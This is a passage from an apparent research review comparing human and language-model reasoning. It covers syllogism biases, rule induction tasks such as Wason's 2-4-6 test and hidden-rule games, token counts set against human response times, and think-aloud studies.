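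Evidence on whether more thinking reduces other biases is mixed. *DERELAB* (2026) reports that thinking mode suppressed confirmation bias in Qwen3-32B on problems where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from four families on judgement biases such as anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant starting number. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its ordinary counterpart, and no model became reliably less biased as it thought longer. Neither study is about strict deduction, so both provide only weak evidence of how more thinking would affect bias on syllogisms.

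Replacing familiar words with symbols removes belief as a source of error, but the choice of notation can also affect how well a model does. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to label conclusions as true, false or unknown, with the premises in English or in various logical notations. On one test of 61 problems, the larger model scored 0.69 out of 1 with English and 0.28 with standard first-order logic. The smaller one scored 0.13 with English and 0.35 with a compact notation of plus and minus signs. The logic was the same each time, so these models hadn't learned rules that work regardless of notation. A person would also struggle with an unfamiliar notation, but the study tested no people, so its results show only whether the models get the right answers.

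### Fallacies that a theory predicts

Richardson and colleagues looked for human-like errors without relying on believable conclusions. They used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which draws partly on research on mental models. On this theory, people treat a premise as raising a question with several possible answers, then discard the answers that don't seem to match the next piece of information. This is efficient, but people sometimes discard an answer too soon.

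In one example, people are told that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. They are also told that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have a queen and another player a jack while Sally has a king. But about 60% of people say it does follow, because Sally's king seems to fit the first possibility.

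Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy and gave them to 38 models released up to early 2025. The models answered 40.6% correctly on average. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, were no more accurate, but the theory predicted a larger share of their errors. The rank correlation between rating and that share was 0.36.

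This correlation is modest and concerns the mix of errors. Richardson and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's rating and how often it committed the predicted fallacies overall. They also did not test people on these 383 problems. The errors are human-like only if the theory correctly predicts what people would do on new problems, many of them more complicated than the card example.

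They also presented the premises in reverse order, which doesn't change what follows logically but often affects people's answers. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies became correct answers, as did 68% of GPT-4.5's. Some would probably have changed on a second attempt anyway, because the comparison includes only problems the model first got wrong. Even so, an effect of order is hard to reconcile with a procedure that depends only on the logical form of the premises. It fits a process that takes in premises one at a time and narrows the possibilities early, although a model could also be sensitive to order for reasons unrelated to how people reason.

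### Familiar and unfamiliar orderings

In the most direct comparison, Russin and colleagues gave people and models the same kind of deduction and looked at what made it hard. If Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, then Leo is taller than Zoe. A reasoner has to connect three statements to work this out, whereas most people know that windmills are larger than toasters just by comparing two sizes they already know.

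These two strategies should produce opposite patterns of error as the items get further apart in the order. Comparisons between items of familiar size get easier, because a large difference, such as that between a windmill and a toaster, is hard to mistake. Comparisons get harder when the order is new, because a longer chain has more steps where a mistake can occur.

Russin and colleagues taught 40 people one ordering of seven items, then tested them on that ordering and on new items with the relations displayed. Accuracy rose with the distance between items in the ordering when the items were familiar, and fell with distance when they were new. They also asked 18 language models about familiar facts, such as the populations of countries, and about the heights of invented people. Fifteen of the models showed the same pattern.

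A second experiment set the two strategies against each other. People read eight statements that ordered nine animals by weight. The statements matched reality for 49 participants, while the other 50 saw a shuffled order in which a dog might be heavier than a horse. The second group made more mistakes, especially when the correct answer conflicted with what they knew. The models had a similar problem when the statements reversed a real ordering. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, direct answers were more accurate with true statements than with reversed ones. Giving the models more room to reason improved their accuracy on the reversed statements in 98 of the combinations.

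This is good evidence for shared patterns of error, and better than most because people did closely matched tasks. But the patterns are quite general. Any reasoner with a 95% chance of getting each link right, whether a person, a language model or a simple program with an unreliable memory, will be about 74% accurate over six links. Russin and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with distant pairs partly because their fixed number of layers limits how many links they can follow before they start writing. People may have trouble for a different reason, such as having to keep several relations in mind at once.

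Russin and colleagues also intervened inside Qwen3-32B. Removing information about rank from its internal representations made it worse at familiar comparisons but didn't harm its answers after reasoning. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the given statements had roughly the opposite effect. So the model seems to use two partly separate mechanisms, and its answers alone couldn't have provided evidence of this. The evidence for a similarity to people is weaker. Russin and colleagues compare the second result with patients who had prefrontal cortex damage and couldn't order names from scrambled premises. Both people and models may need to select the relevant statements, but they could do so in very different ways.

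### Accuracy and resemblance

People make systematic mistakes, so a model that makes none must answer some questions differently. If 60% of people wrongly conclude that Mary has an ace, a model that always gets this right will disagree with most of them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday questions about cause and effect. The 142 people tested were right 71% of the time on average, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. Both models matched people's responses less closely than some weaker models did.

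The errors that remain can still be human-like. In Richardson and colleagues' study, the predicted errors made up a larger share of the mistakes of higher-rated models. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that more accurate models made errors on rule-finding puzzles that were harder to tell from people's, though people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. This comparison becomes difficult as models improve, because there are fewer errors to compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged fewer than 1 in 200 of Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms.

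Higher accuracy is even weaker evidence of how a model reasons. Poddar and colleagues ask whether the best models are becoming formal logic engines, but mental-model theory would also predict a near-perfect score for someone who always looks for a counterexample. To distinguish the two, researchers need problems that are hard for one procedure and easy for the other. A long proof with only one possible situation at each stage should be hard for a reasoner that applies formal rules, while a short argument with many possible situations should be hard for one that has to imagine them.

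## Does a chain of thought infer rules as people do?

The premises of a deduction determine its conclusion, but several rules can usually explain the same examples. To find the right one, a person or a model has to think of possible rules, choose between them, and notice when the choice was wrong. A model might do one of these as people do but differ from them in the others.

### Testing a guess

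In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the numbers followed a rule. People could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many assumed the rule was something like "even numbers increasing by two" and proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12. These fitted, but the actual rule was "any three increasing numbers", and few people found it.

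Psychologists traditionally attribute this to confirmation bias, an irrational preference for evidence that supports one's beliefs. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) builds on a more charitable explanation from Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987), that positive testing is a reasonable habit that happens to fail on this task. A positive test is an example that should fit the rule if the guess is right, and a negative test is one that shouldn't. If the guess is too broad, a positive test can expose the mistake. Suppose the rule is "even numbers increasing by two" and someone guesses "any increasing numbers". If they try 1, 5, 9, which fits their guess, they will learn that it breaks the rule. If the guess is too narrow, as in Wason's task, only a negative test such as 1, 2, 3 can expose the mistake.

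### Weighing rules against each other

Induction can also extend a property from one category to another. If people learn that robins have a certain enzyme, they usually think sparrows are more likely than penguins to have it. Daniel Osherson and colleagues argued in 1990 that such judgements depend on how similar the categories are, and on how typical and varied the examples are. Finding the enzyme in both robins and penguins is better evidence that birds in general have it than finding it in robins and sparrows.

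Bayesian theories treat both kinds of induction as weighing hypotheses. Each hypothesis *h* has a prior probability, which reflects how plausible it was before any examples. The learner multiplies this by how probable the examples *d* would be if *h* were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(h|d) = P(h) P(d|h) / Σ_h′ P(h′) P(d|h′).

Suppose a machine prints random numbers between 1 and 100 that obey a hidden rule. The rule is either "even numbers", which allows 50 numbers, or "multiples of 10", which allows 10. "Even numbers" seems the more natural rule, so we give it a prior of 0.8. The machine then prints 20, 60 and 30.

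| Numbers so far | Even numbers: prior × fit | Multiples of 10: prior × fit | Probability of multiples of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.8 × 1/50 = 0.016 | 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.02 | 56% |
| 20, 60 | 0.00032 | 0.002 | 86% |
| 20, 60, 30 | 0.0000064 | 0.0002 | 97% |

All three numbers fit both rules, but a machine that prints any even number would be unlikely to print three multiples of 10 in a row. If the next number is 34, "multiples of 10" is ruled out and "even numbers" becomes certain. A learner who had already discarded "even numbers" would have no rule left.

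Bayesian models of this kind have predicted well how people learn rules. In a 2016 experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, people saw sets of shapes and had to work out which ones were "wudsy", a made-up word that might mean "blue or small, but not both". The best models built candidate rules from concepts such as "and", "or" and "not", then scored them against the examples. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave the same task to language models, which have no such concepts built in. They report that the language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian models did, but made different predictions about which rules people infer.

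That is some of the better evidence that models learn rules as people do. But the task requires only a label for each object, so it doesn't show whether a written chain of thought would make a model more like a person or less.

### Committing too early

A Bayesian learner keeps every rule under consideration and adjusts the weight of each, whereas an ordinary chain of thought is a single sequence of text. Once a model has written "the rule must be multiples of 10", it predicts the rest of the text partly from that claim, and a natural continuation is to work out what follows from it. The remaining steps are then deductions from a guess, so they can all be valid and the answer still wrong. A chain can also list several rules and test each one, and reasoning models often go back and revise earlier conclusions, but the format doesn't ensure that a model will do either.

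A longer chain also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If ten steps each have an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Real steps aren't independent, though. If a single misreading of the question caused all the errors, the whole chain would be right 95% of the time, as often as each step. Even with independent steps, a model that corrected half of its mistakes would get all ten right about 78% of the time. Mistakes can also occur in steps that don't affect the answer. The 60% figure illustrates how quickly small error rates can add up, but it isn't an estimate for any actual model.

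### Proposing many rules and testing them

Alternatively, a model can propose several rules and software can test them. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), Ruocheng Wang and colleagues had a model write candidate rules in English and turn them into programs, then ran the programs on the examples. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that models were very good at proposing rules when a separate program filtered them, but often misapplied their own rules.

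*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of search with people on 100 puzzles about lists of numbers. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove repeats and sort from largest to smallest, so the list 7, 2, 7, 91, 19, 19, 5, 44 becomes 91, 44, 19, 7, 5, 2. The model wrote 64 hypotheses for each puzzle and condensed them into eight. It then wrote eight programs for each condensed hypothesis and had up to three rounds to repair any that failed on the examples.

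The search learned about as many rules as people did after the same number of examples. GPT-4o and Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, learned noticeably fewer when they wrote a program directly from the examples. Parab and colleagues attribute the difference to the hypotheses written in English, but the search could also use up to 257 model calls per puzzle and test and repair its programs, while the direct method had no chance to fix its program. A fairer comparison would let the direct method write and test as many programs as the search.

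The written hypotheses also mattered less to the search's success than the method's name suggests. Another model judged that the 64 hypotheses included the right rule in only 46% of trials, yet the search predicted the next list correctly in 62%. In about a fifth of trials, it succeeded even though neither the original hypotheses nor the summaries contained the right rule. Repairing the programs may have uncovered the rule, or a wrong rule may have happened to give the right list. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model had written down the correct rule. The search learned at about the same rate as people, but it seems unlikely that people learn by considering 64 hypotheses at a time.

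### Four games with hidden rules

*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) argued that chain-of-thought reasoning can make models worse at induction. The researchers tested models on chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack, adding invented rules to the normal ones in each game. In the dice game, for example, a roll with a prime total might beat everything else. In chess, one piece might move any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. The models read a transcript of play and had to state the rules. GPT-4o judged whether each answer meant the same as the real rule.

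Jin and colleagues compared four ordinary models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) with four reasoning models from the same developers (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini). Most models got over 90% of normal rules right, but the reasoning models did worse on special rules in all four games. The table shows chess results averaged over six normal and six special rules, and includes two reasoning models that the researchers added as a check.

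| Model | Reasoning model? | Normal rules | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| o1 | Yes | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| o3 | Yes | 98.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 92.6% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Yes | 95.6% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Yes | 97.1% | 16.8% |

These gaps are large, but comparing separate models can't show that thinking caused them. Jin and colleagues list their main version of DeepSeek-R1 at 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. They added o1 and the newer R1 to reduce such differences, and both still did badly, so size is less likely to explain the whole gap.

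They came closest to isolating the chain of thought when they gave GPT-4o the chess problems again with an instruction to think step by step. It averaged 41.6% on special rules, compared with 41.3% without the instruction, so a plain chain of thought made almost no difference. The reasoning models' problem may come from their much longer chains or from something else about their training.

The scoring also has two weaknesses. GPT-4o judged its own answers as well as those of other models. Three people agreed with all 100 judgements that Jin and colleagues checked, but these were all about o3's answers, so the check couldn't show whether GPT-4o judged its own answers too leniently.

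The other weakness is that a transcript may fit more than one rule. For example, a chess piece might make only three moves, each taking it three squares sideways and one down. One of the special rules, "three squares in one direction, then one square down", would explain these moves, but so would another, "any distance in a straight line, then one square diagonally", since the piece could have gone two squares sideways and then one diagonally. A model that chose the wrong rule would get no credit, even though its rule explained every move it had seen.

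### Three sources of error and three remedies

Jin and colleagues explain the failures with a mathematical model in which each reasoning step adjusts a belief. If *m* is the belief and *y* the right answer, step *k* produces the evidence

g_k = α_k (y − m_{k−1}) + ε_k,

and the new belief is

m_k = m_{k−1} + γ_k g_k.

The value α measures how well the step addresses the problem. It is 1 if the step leads directly to the answer, 0 if the step is irrelevant and negative if it leads away from the answer. The term ε is random error in carrying out the step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model adjusts its belief. Reasoning can therefore fail because a step addresses the wrong question, answers its question badly or ends the reasoning at the wrong time. Jin and colleagues call these breakdown, solving and summary errors.

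They also claim to prove that the expected error first falls and then rises as a chain gets longer, so that there is always an ideal length. This doesn't follow from their formula in the simplest case. If α and γ are constant, *b* is the squared error of the first guess and σ² is the variance of the random error, the expected squared error after *N* steps is

E(N) = c + (b − c)ρ^{2N}, where ρ = 1 − αγ and c = γ²σ² / (1 − ρ²).

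As long as α is positive, this moves steadily towards *c*. On average, each extra step therefore helps if the first guess is worse than *c* and hurts if it is better. An intermediate length can be best only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, for example because they are noisier. That may well happen in real chains, but the theory has to assume it.

The researchers also read failed chains from three reasoning models. Depending on the model and game, 79% to 95% of the failures were solving errors. The most common kind, which they call math overuse, accounted for 40% to 61% of all failures. In one chess example, a piece moved from b1 to i3, seven squares across and two up. The true rule was a straight line followed by two squares vertically, but the model calculated the straight-line distance, about 7.28, and concluded that the piece could move anywhere within a distance of about 8.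 The analysis covers only reasoning models, so it can't show whether ordinary models avoided such mistakes or made them less often.

Jin and colleagues then tried three remedies: a template that had the model identify the pieces, propose rules and check them; an example of how to reason through a game; and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on the special chess rules.

| Remedy | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-Mini | QwQ |
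|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 13.7% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Template | 22.3% | 18.1% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| Example reasoning | 45.1% | 36.3% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
| Token limit | 30.1% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 14.0% |
| All three | 50.0% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 21.6% |

The example reasoning helped most, but it ended with a hint that no maths was needed. Like Pradhan and Goley's checklist for spotting impossible statistics, it relies on someone knowing in advance what mistake the model will make. With all three remedies, o3 did better than GPT-4o did without any, but the ordinary models might have improved with the same help. The token limit is more informative about the effect of length. It raised o3's accuracy by 13 percentage points, which suggests that some of its long chains were harmful, but it helped DeepSeek-R1 much less.

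### Wason's task with newer models

Newer reasoning models have done better on a different test of induction. Bertolazzi and colleagues adapted Wason's task to categories. A model might be given "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". It then proposes other triples and is told whether each one fits the rule. If it guesses "vertebrates" and tests only other vertebrates, the answer will always be yes. To find out that the rule is broader, it has to try something like three insects.

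Twelve models were tested on 100 games of up to 20 turns each. The best ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the rule in 41% of games, while the reasoning models GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 75% and 68%. However, two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, found it in only 12% and 21%, less than any ordinary model.

The successful models more often tried examples that should fail if their guess was right. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the ordinary models. The rank correlation between a model's share of positive tests and its success rate was −0.78. This supports the idea that reasoning helps when it leads a model to look for evidence against its guess. But the ordinary models also had to write a hypothesis and a reason for every test, so they did some written reasoning too. The models also differed in training, as they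 did in Jin and colleagues' games.

These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because Jin and colleagues' models had to explain a fixed transcript, while these models could choose their own examples. A model that commits too early to a rule can recover if its next test proves the rule wrong, but a fixed transcript may not contain an example that does so. Finding out whether current reasoning models would still do badly on the four games would require repeating the original experiment.

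### Tasks where deliberation harms people

People sometimes do worse at a task when they deliberate, and in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested whether models also do worse at such tasks when they write a chain of thought. Chain of thought clearly lowered performance on three of the six tasks they took from psychology: learning an artificial grammar from example strings, recognising faces, and learning labels for items when the obvious pattern has exceptions. On the grammar task, o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did with direct answers.

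In the grammar task, a form of induction, people can often tell which strings belong without being able to state the rule. Trying to put the rule into words may distract them from patterns they have picked up without noticing, and something similar might happen in models.

The parallel with people failed on the other three tasks, where chain of thought had mixed effects: spotting logical inconsistencies, using spatial intuition, and choosing between options with many features. People can easily lose track of a long list of features while they deliberate, but a model has the whole list in its prompt. So we can't assume that chain of thought will hurt a model wherever deliberation hurts people, because that depends on why people find the task hard.

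### Finding a rule and applying it

A model can fail an induction test because it didn't find the rule or because it found the rule but applied it badly. Kewei Cheng and colleagues separated the two in *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024) by having models infer a rule from examples and write it as a function, which ordinary software then ran. Accuracy was close to perfect in most cases. The same kinds of models had more trouble with deduction, where they had to follow rules they were given, especially unfamiliar ones such as arithmetic in an unusual number base. But the rules in these tests were easy to express as code, which isn't true of every rule.

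*IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the whole process in agents. Its agent proposes a hypothesis (abduction), makes a plan to test or use it (deduction), and revises it after seeing the results (induction). The study compared this agent with ReAct, which doesn't use explicit hypotheses, on a set of 300 puzzles called RULEARN. The puzzles involved finding unknown numbers in a mathematical function, working out the code to an escape room from the paintings inside, or learning how a "reactor" combines strings of letters. For example, the reactor might turn AB and CDE into CDABE by inserting one string into the middle of the other.

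Fifty people also attempted some of the puzzles, following the same stages as the agent. The table shows how many puzzles they and GPT-4o solved within 15 steps.

| Solver | Functions | Escape room | Reactor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with ReAct | 62% | 45% | 23% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o with IDEA | 73% | 51% | 27% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o, already told the rule | 77% | 91% | 30% | 66.0% |
| People | 66% | 56% | 68% | 63.3% |

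Explicit hypotheses improved GPT-4o's performance by only 7 percentage points overall. Its main difficulty varied by puzzle. In the escape room, telling it the rule raised its success rate to 91%, so the difficulty was mostly in finding the rule. In the reactor puzzles, it solved only 30% even when given the rule, less than half the rate of people who had to discover the rule themselves. The reactor result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that applying a rule can be harder for a model than finding it.

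People and models also revised their hypotheses differently. Three of the researchers rated the hypotheses for half of the puzzles. They judged GPT-4o's first guess right about 30% of the time, and people's about 10%. But about 40% of people's revisions improved on the previous hypothesis, compared with fewer than 20% of the models'. The models often failed to detect when an observation contradicted their hypothesis. This is the most direct evidence that models commit to a rule too early, but the models date from 2024 or before and weren't trained to write long chains of thought. He and colleagues imposed the three stages on both the agent and the people, so the stages aren't evidence that the two reason alike.

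People also did better than models in a more recent comparison, *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026). The models played a text adventure in which the weapon that defeats a guardian depends on the guardian's traits. For example, the guardian's class might determine the weapon's size, and its role might determine the weapon's colour. The model has to infer the rule from accounts of earlier fights, then buy the right weapon and use it. Unlike Jin and colleagues' transcripts, these accounts always contain enough information to identify the rule.

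On average, people beat the strongest model by 13% on a measure of success that accounts for efficiency, and by 30% on stating the rule. Only seven people took part, and the models included smaller versions such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the exact gaps may not mean much. But the larger gap on stating the rule suggests that models can sometimes act on a pattern without being able to put the rule into words, much as people do with an artificial grammar.

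## Comparing people's effort and spoken thoughts with models' written steps

Shared answers and errors are weak evidence of a shared procedure, so researchers have also compared what happens before the answer. They compare effort, estimated from the time people take and the number of tokens a model writes. They also compare the steps in a model's chain of thought with what people say while they work.

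### Response times and token counts

The best-known comparison of effort is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025). The published version covers seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, everyday causal judgements and ARC puzzles, where the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the problem. The models wrote most on the problems that took people longest.

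A correlation measures how closely people's times track models' token counts, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relation. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 across problems within the same task and was 0.97 across the task averages. The 0.57 is more informative, and means that token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in people's times within a typical task. The 0.97 rests on only seven points, and a few large differences between tasks are enough to produce a high correlation. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while the ARC puzzles took the most of both.

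Other researchers have found the same relation with new tasks. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people took longer over the content-moderation dilemmas on which six models wrote more tokens. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, chose abduction because the form of a deduction can make it look hard. A model might have learned to write more whenever it sees an awkward form of syllogism, whether or not it needs the extra steps, but a choice between two explanations has no such form for it to recognize.

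Arthur timed 120 people on 40 problems each, drawn from a set of 160, and gave all 160 to seven reasoning models and to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model instructed to think step by step. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The solver has to choose whether this is better explained by Alec jumping up in front of everyone or by his phone ringing during a performance. The phone is the better explanation.

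Longer problems take longer to read, and in this experiment length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with people's times. Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which remove the effect of length. If *x* is the time, *y* the token count and *z* the length, all on a logarithmic scale, the partial correlation is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose a model's token count correlated 0.6 with length and was otherwise unrelated to people's times. The ordinary correlation between tokens and times would still be about 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40, but the partial correlation would be 0. The table gives the partial correlations that Arthur found and each model's accuracy. People's average accuracy was 78.8%.

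| Model | Partial correlation with people's times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 0.36 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 89.4% |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 0.30 | 88.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 0.23 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 | 83.8% |

All eight correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, and some probably understate the match, since a model's token count varies between attempts. When Arthur averaged 25 attempts by GPT-OSS-20B, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to about 0.55. But the least accurate model matched people most closely, so better reasoning alone doesn't make models more like people on this measure.

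It is also unclear how much the training of reasoning models contributes. Developers made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, but the difference between their correlations, 0.33 and 0.20, could be due to chance. Hu and Wang cite stronger evidence from an earlier study that Hu led, in which models trained to imitate the chains of reasoning models matched people's times less well than the models they imitated, with average correlations of 0.34 and 0.64. Imitating the style of long reasoning was apparently not enough for them to learn which problems to reason about at greater length.

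Arthur also reports that people and R1 tended to make errors on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 solved, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, which is about what guessing between two options would give. Some of these problems may be ambiguous, with an official answer that half of all readers would reasonably reject. A person and a model could then both "fail" without reasoning alike.

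### A shared ranking of difficulty without a shared procedure

In a reply to de Varda and colleagues, Marin Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer on longer journeys, but that doesn't show that they move in the same way. Some features of a problem mean more work for almost any method. For example, a sum with three numbers needs one more addition than a sum with two, regardless of who does it or how.

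Hu and Wang compared easy and hard arithmetic problems that differed in one feature, such as the number of digits. Two GPT-OSS models wrote more tokens for the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons. This counts against the idea that models write at length regardless of difficulty, but most of these features would add steps to any method of calculation. Having to carry a digit clearly slowed people down when the problem was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed a similar asymmetry. That result is harder to explain by the number of steps.

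Ivan Vankov and colleagues raised a different objection, that the length of a model's chain might reflect a learned habit more than the work a problem requires. When they increased the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks, and the model wrote long chains even for 2 + 2. Hu and Wang replied that the correlation with people's times stays the same at every effort setting, which they take as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens. However, the setting barely altered the number of tokens in their experiment, and made practically no difference on arithmetic. A change that small could hardly have disturbed the correlation, so its stability gives their reply only weak support. De Varda and colleagues defend the match as a result of what problems demand of a reasoner, and don't claim that people and models use the same algorithm.

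*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed their data and provides the clearest evidence that people and models can rank problems similarly while behaving differently. It separated differences in length between problems from differences between attempts at the same problem, which a correlation between problems mixes together. Across 400 ARC puzzles, five reasoning models matched people weakly on which puzzles took longer, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.30. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

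Records of people's on-screen actions help explain this. In the fastest quarter of their failed attempts, the median person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Some people apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. The models seldom stopped early when they were failing. Their failed chains also contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful chains of the same length.

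This comparison is limited because each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare attempts by different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. The models also failed most of the puzzles. People and models differed in the same direction on everyday causal judgements, but on a test of relational reasoning the result depended on how Wang fitted the data, and each model had made only five to eight errors. The finding is therefore firm for just one task, but that is enough to show that two reasoners can rank problems similarly while spending their effort quite differently.

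People and models sometimes differ even in which items take them more effort. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) showed people a real Italian word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and asked which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning. In a second experiment, people saw one invented word and chose between two real ones. The number of tokens that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used had no consistent relation to how hard people found an item. People seem to rely on a feel for parts of words, and the models split words into different parts, so people and models may have no common source of difficulty in this task.

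The length of a model's chain only partly matches human effort on sentences that people tend to misread. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first think the man hunted the deer and then have to start again. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 wrote longer chains for sentences like this than for easier versions. But it also wrote about 1,000 tokens for many of the easy ones, which people read without noticing any effort. A correlation between raw token counts and the time people take wouldn't reveal this excess, because adding the same number of tokens to every chain doesn't change the correlation.

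### When spoken thoughts are informative

Token counts don't measure the content of a chain of thought, which can be compared with what people say in think-aloud studies, where they voice whatever comes to mind as they solve a problem. According to the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, these reports are informative when people speak while they work, not afterwards, and voice the thoughts they are already attending to without explaining or justifying them. If someone multiplying 24 by 6 mutters "a hundred and twenty, plus twenty-four", the words are probably a fair record of the intermediate results. Asking them to explain why they chose that method would give them a second task and might change how they do the first. Even under good conditions, people can report little about fast, automatic processes such as recognising a face.

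People's accounts of their own reasons are much less reliable. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. They seem to have inferred a sensible reason, such as the quality of the knit, much as an observer might have done. This doesn't contradict Ericsson and Simon, because the shoppers had never attended to the real cause of their choice. But it does show that a model's chain of thought can leave out the real cause of an answer and still resemble a person's explanation.

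In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24 (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). A language model then turned each transcript into a map of the operations the player had considered. Its maps agreed with those of two human coders somewhat less than the coders agreed with each other, but it coded nearly 5,000 transcripts in under two hours, which would have taken a person about 800 hours.

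The transcripts contain information that answers alone don't. Players solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the rest, and 47% of those who failed a division problem had never tried dividing. They often had more trouble thinking of division than doing it. Players rarely worked backwards, but those who set themselves one subgoal, such as making 12 first, succeeded more often than those who set none (65% against 53%). Players considered more operations in failed games than in successful ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang's result, because a game ended only with a correct solution or after three minutes, so players couldn't give up early.

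The spoken record was far from complete. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded about a fifth of the recordings because they contained nothing relevant, and kept data from 541 of the 640 people.

Another 60 people played in silence, to check whether speaking changes the way people think. On the same problems, the silent players solved 53% and the speaking players 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. The silent players took about 118 seconds on average and the speaking players about 125. The same problems were hard for both groups. An earlier analysis of 94 studies also found no evidence that thinking aloud alters how people perform.

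People keep thinking when they stop talking, so their speech is mostly a report of thinking that would happen anyway. A model's written steps can be part of its reasoning, so they can affect the answer in a way that people's speech usually doesn't, but this doesn't make them a more accurate report of that reasoning.

### Human transcripts beside model transcripts

Wurgaft and colleagues studied only people, but *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares people directly with models. The latest version of the study covers 192,000 chains of thought from 18 models and 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from people, who worked on 30 problems that the models also solved. The researchers looked for 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result, going back to an earlier step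 and judging whether one knows enough to solve the problem.

Nearly every element appears in the models' chains, so people and models differ mainly in how they monitor and direct their own work. The models most often began to construct a solution before they had worked out what the problem involved. Successful attempts by both people and models tended to start by identifying the relevant features and constraints. On loosely defined problems, where no one can simply check the answer, the models' chains also contained less self-monitoring than people's transcripts.

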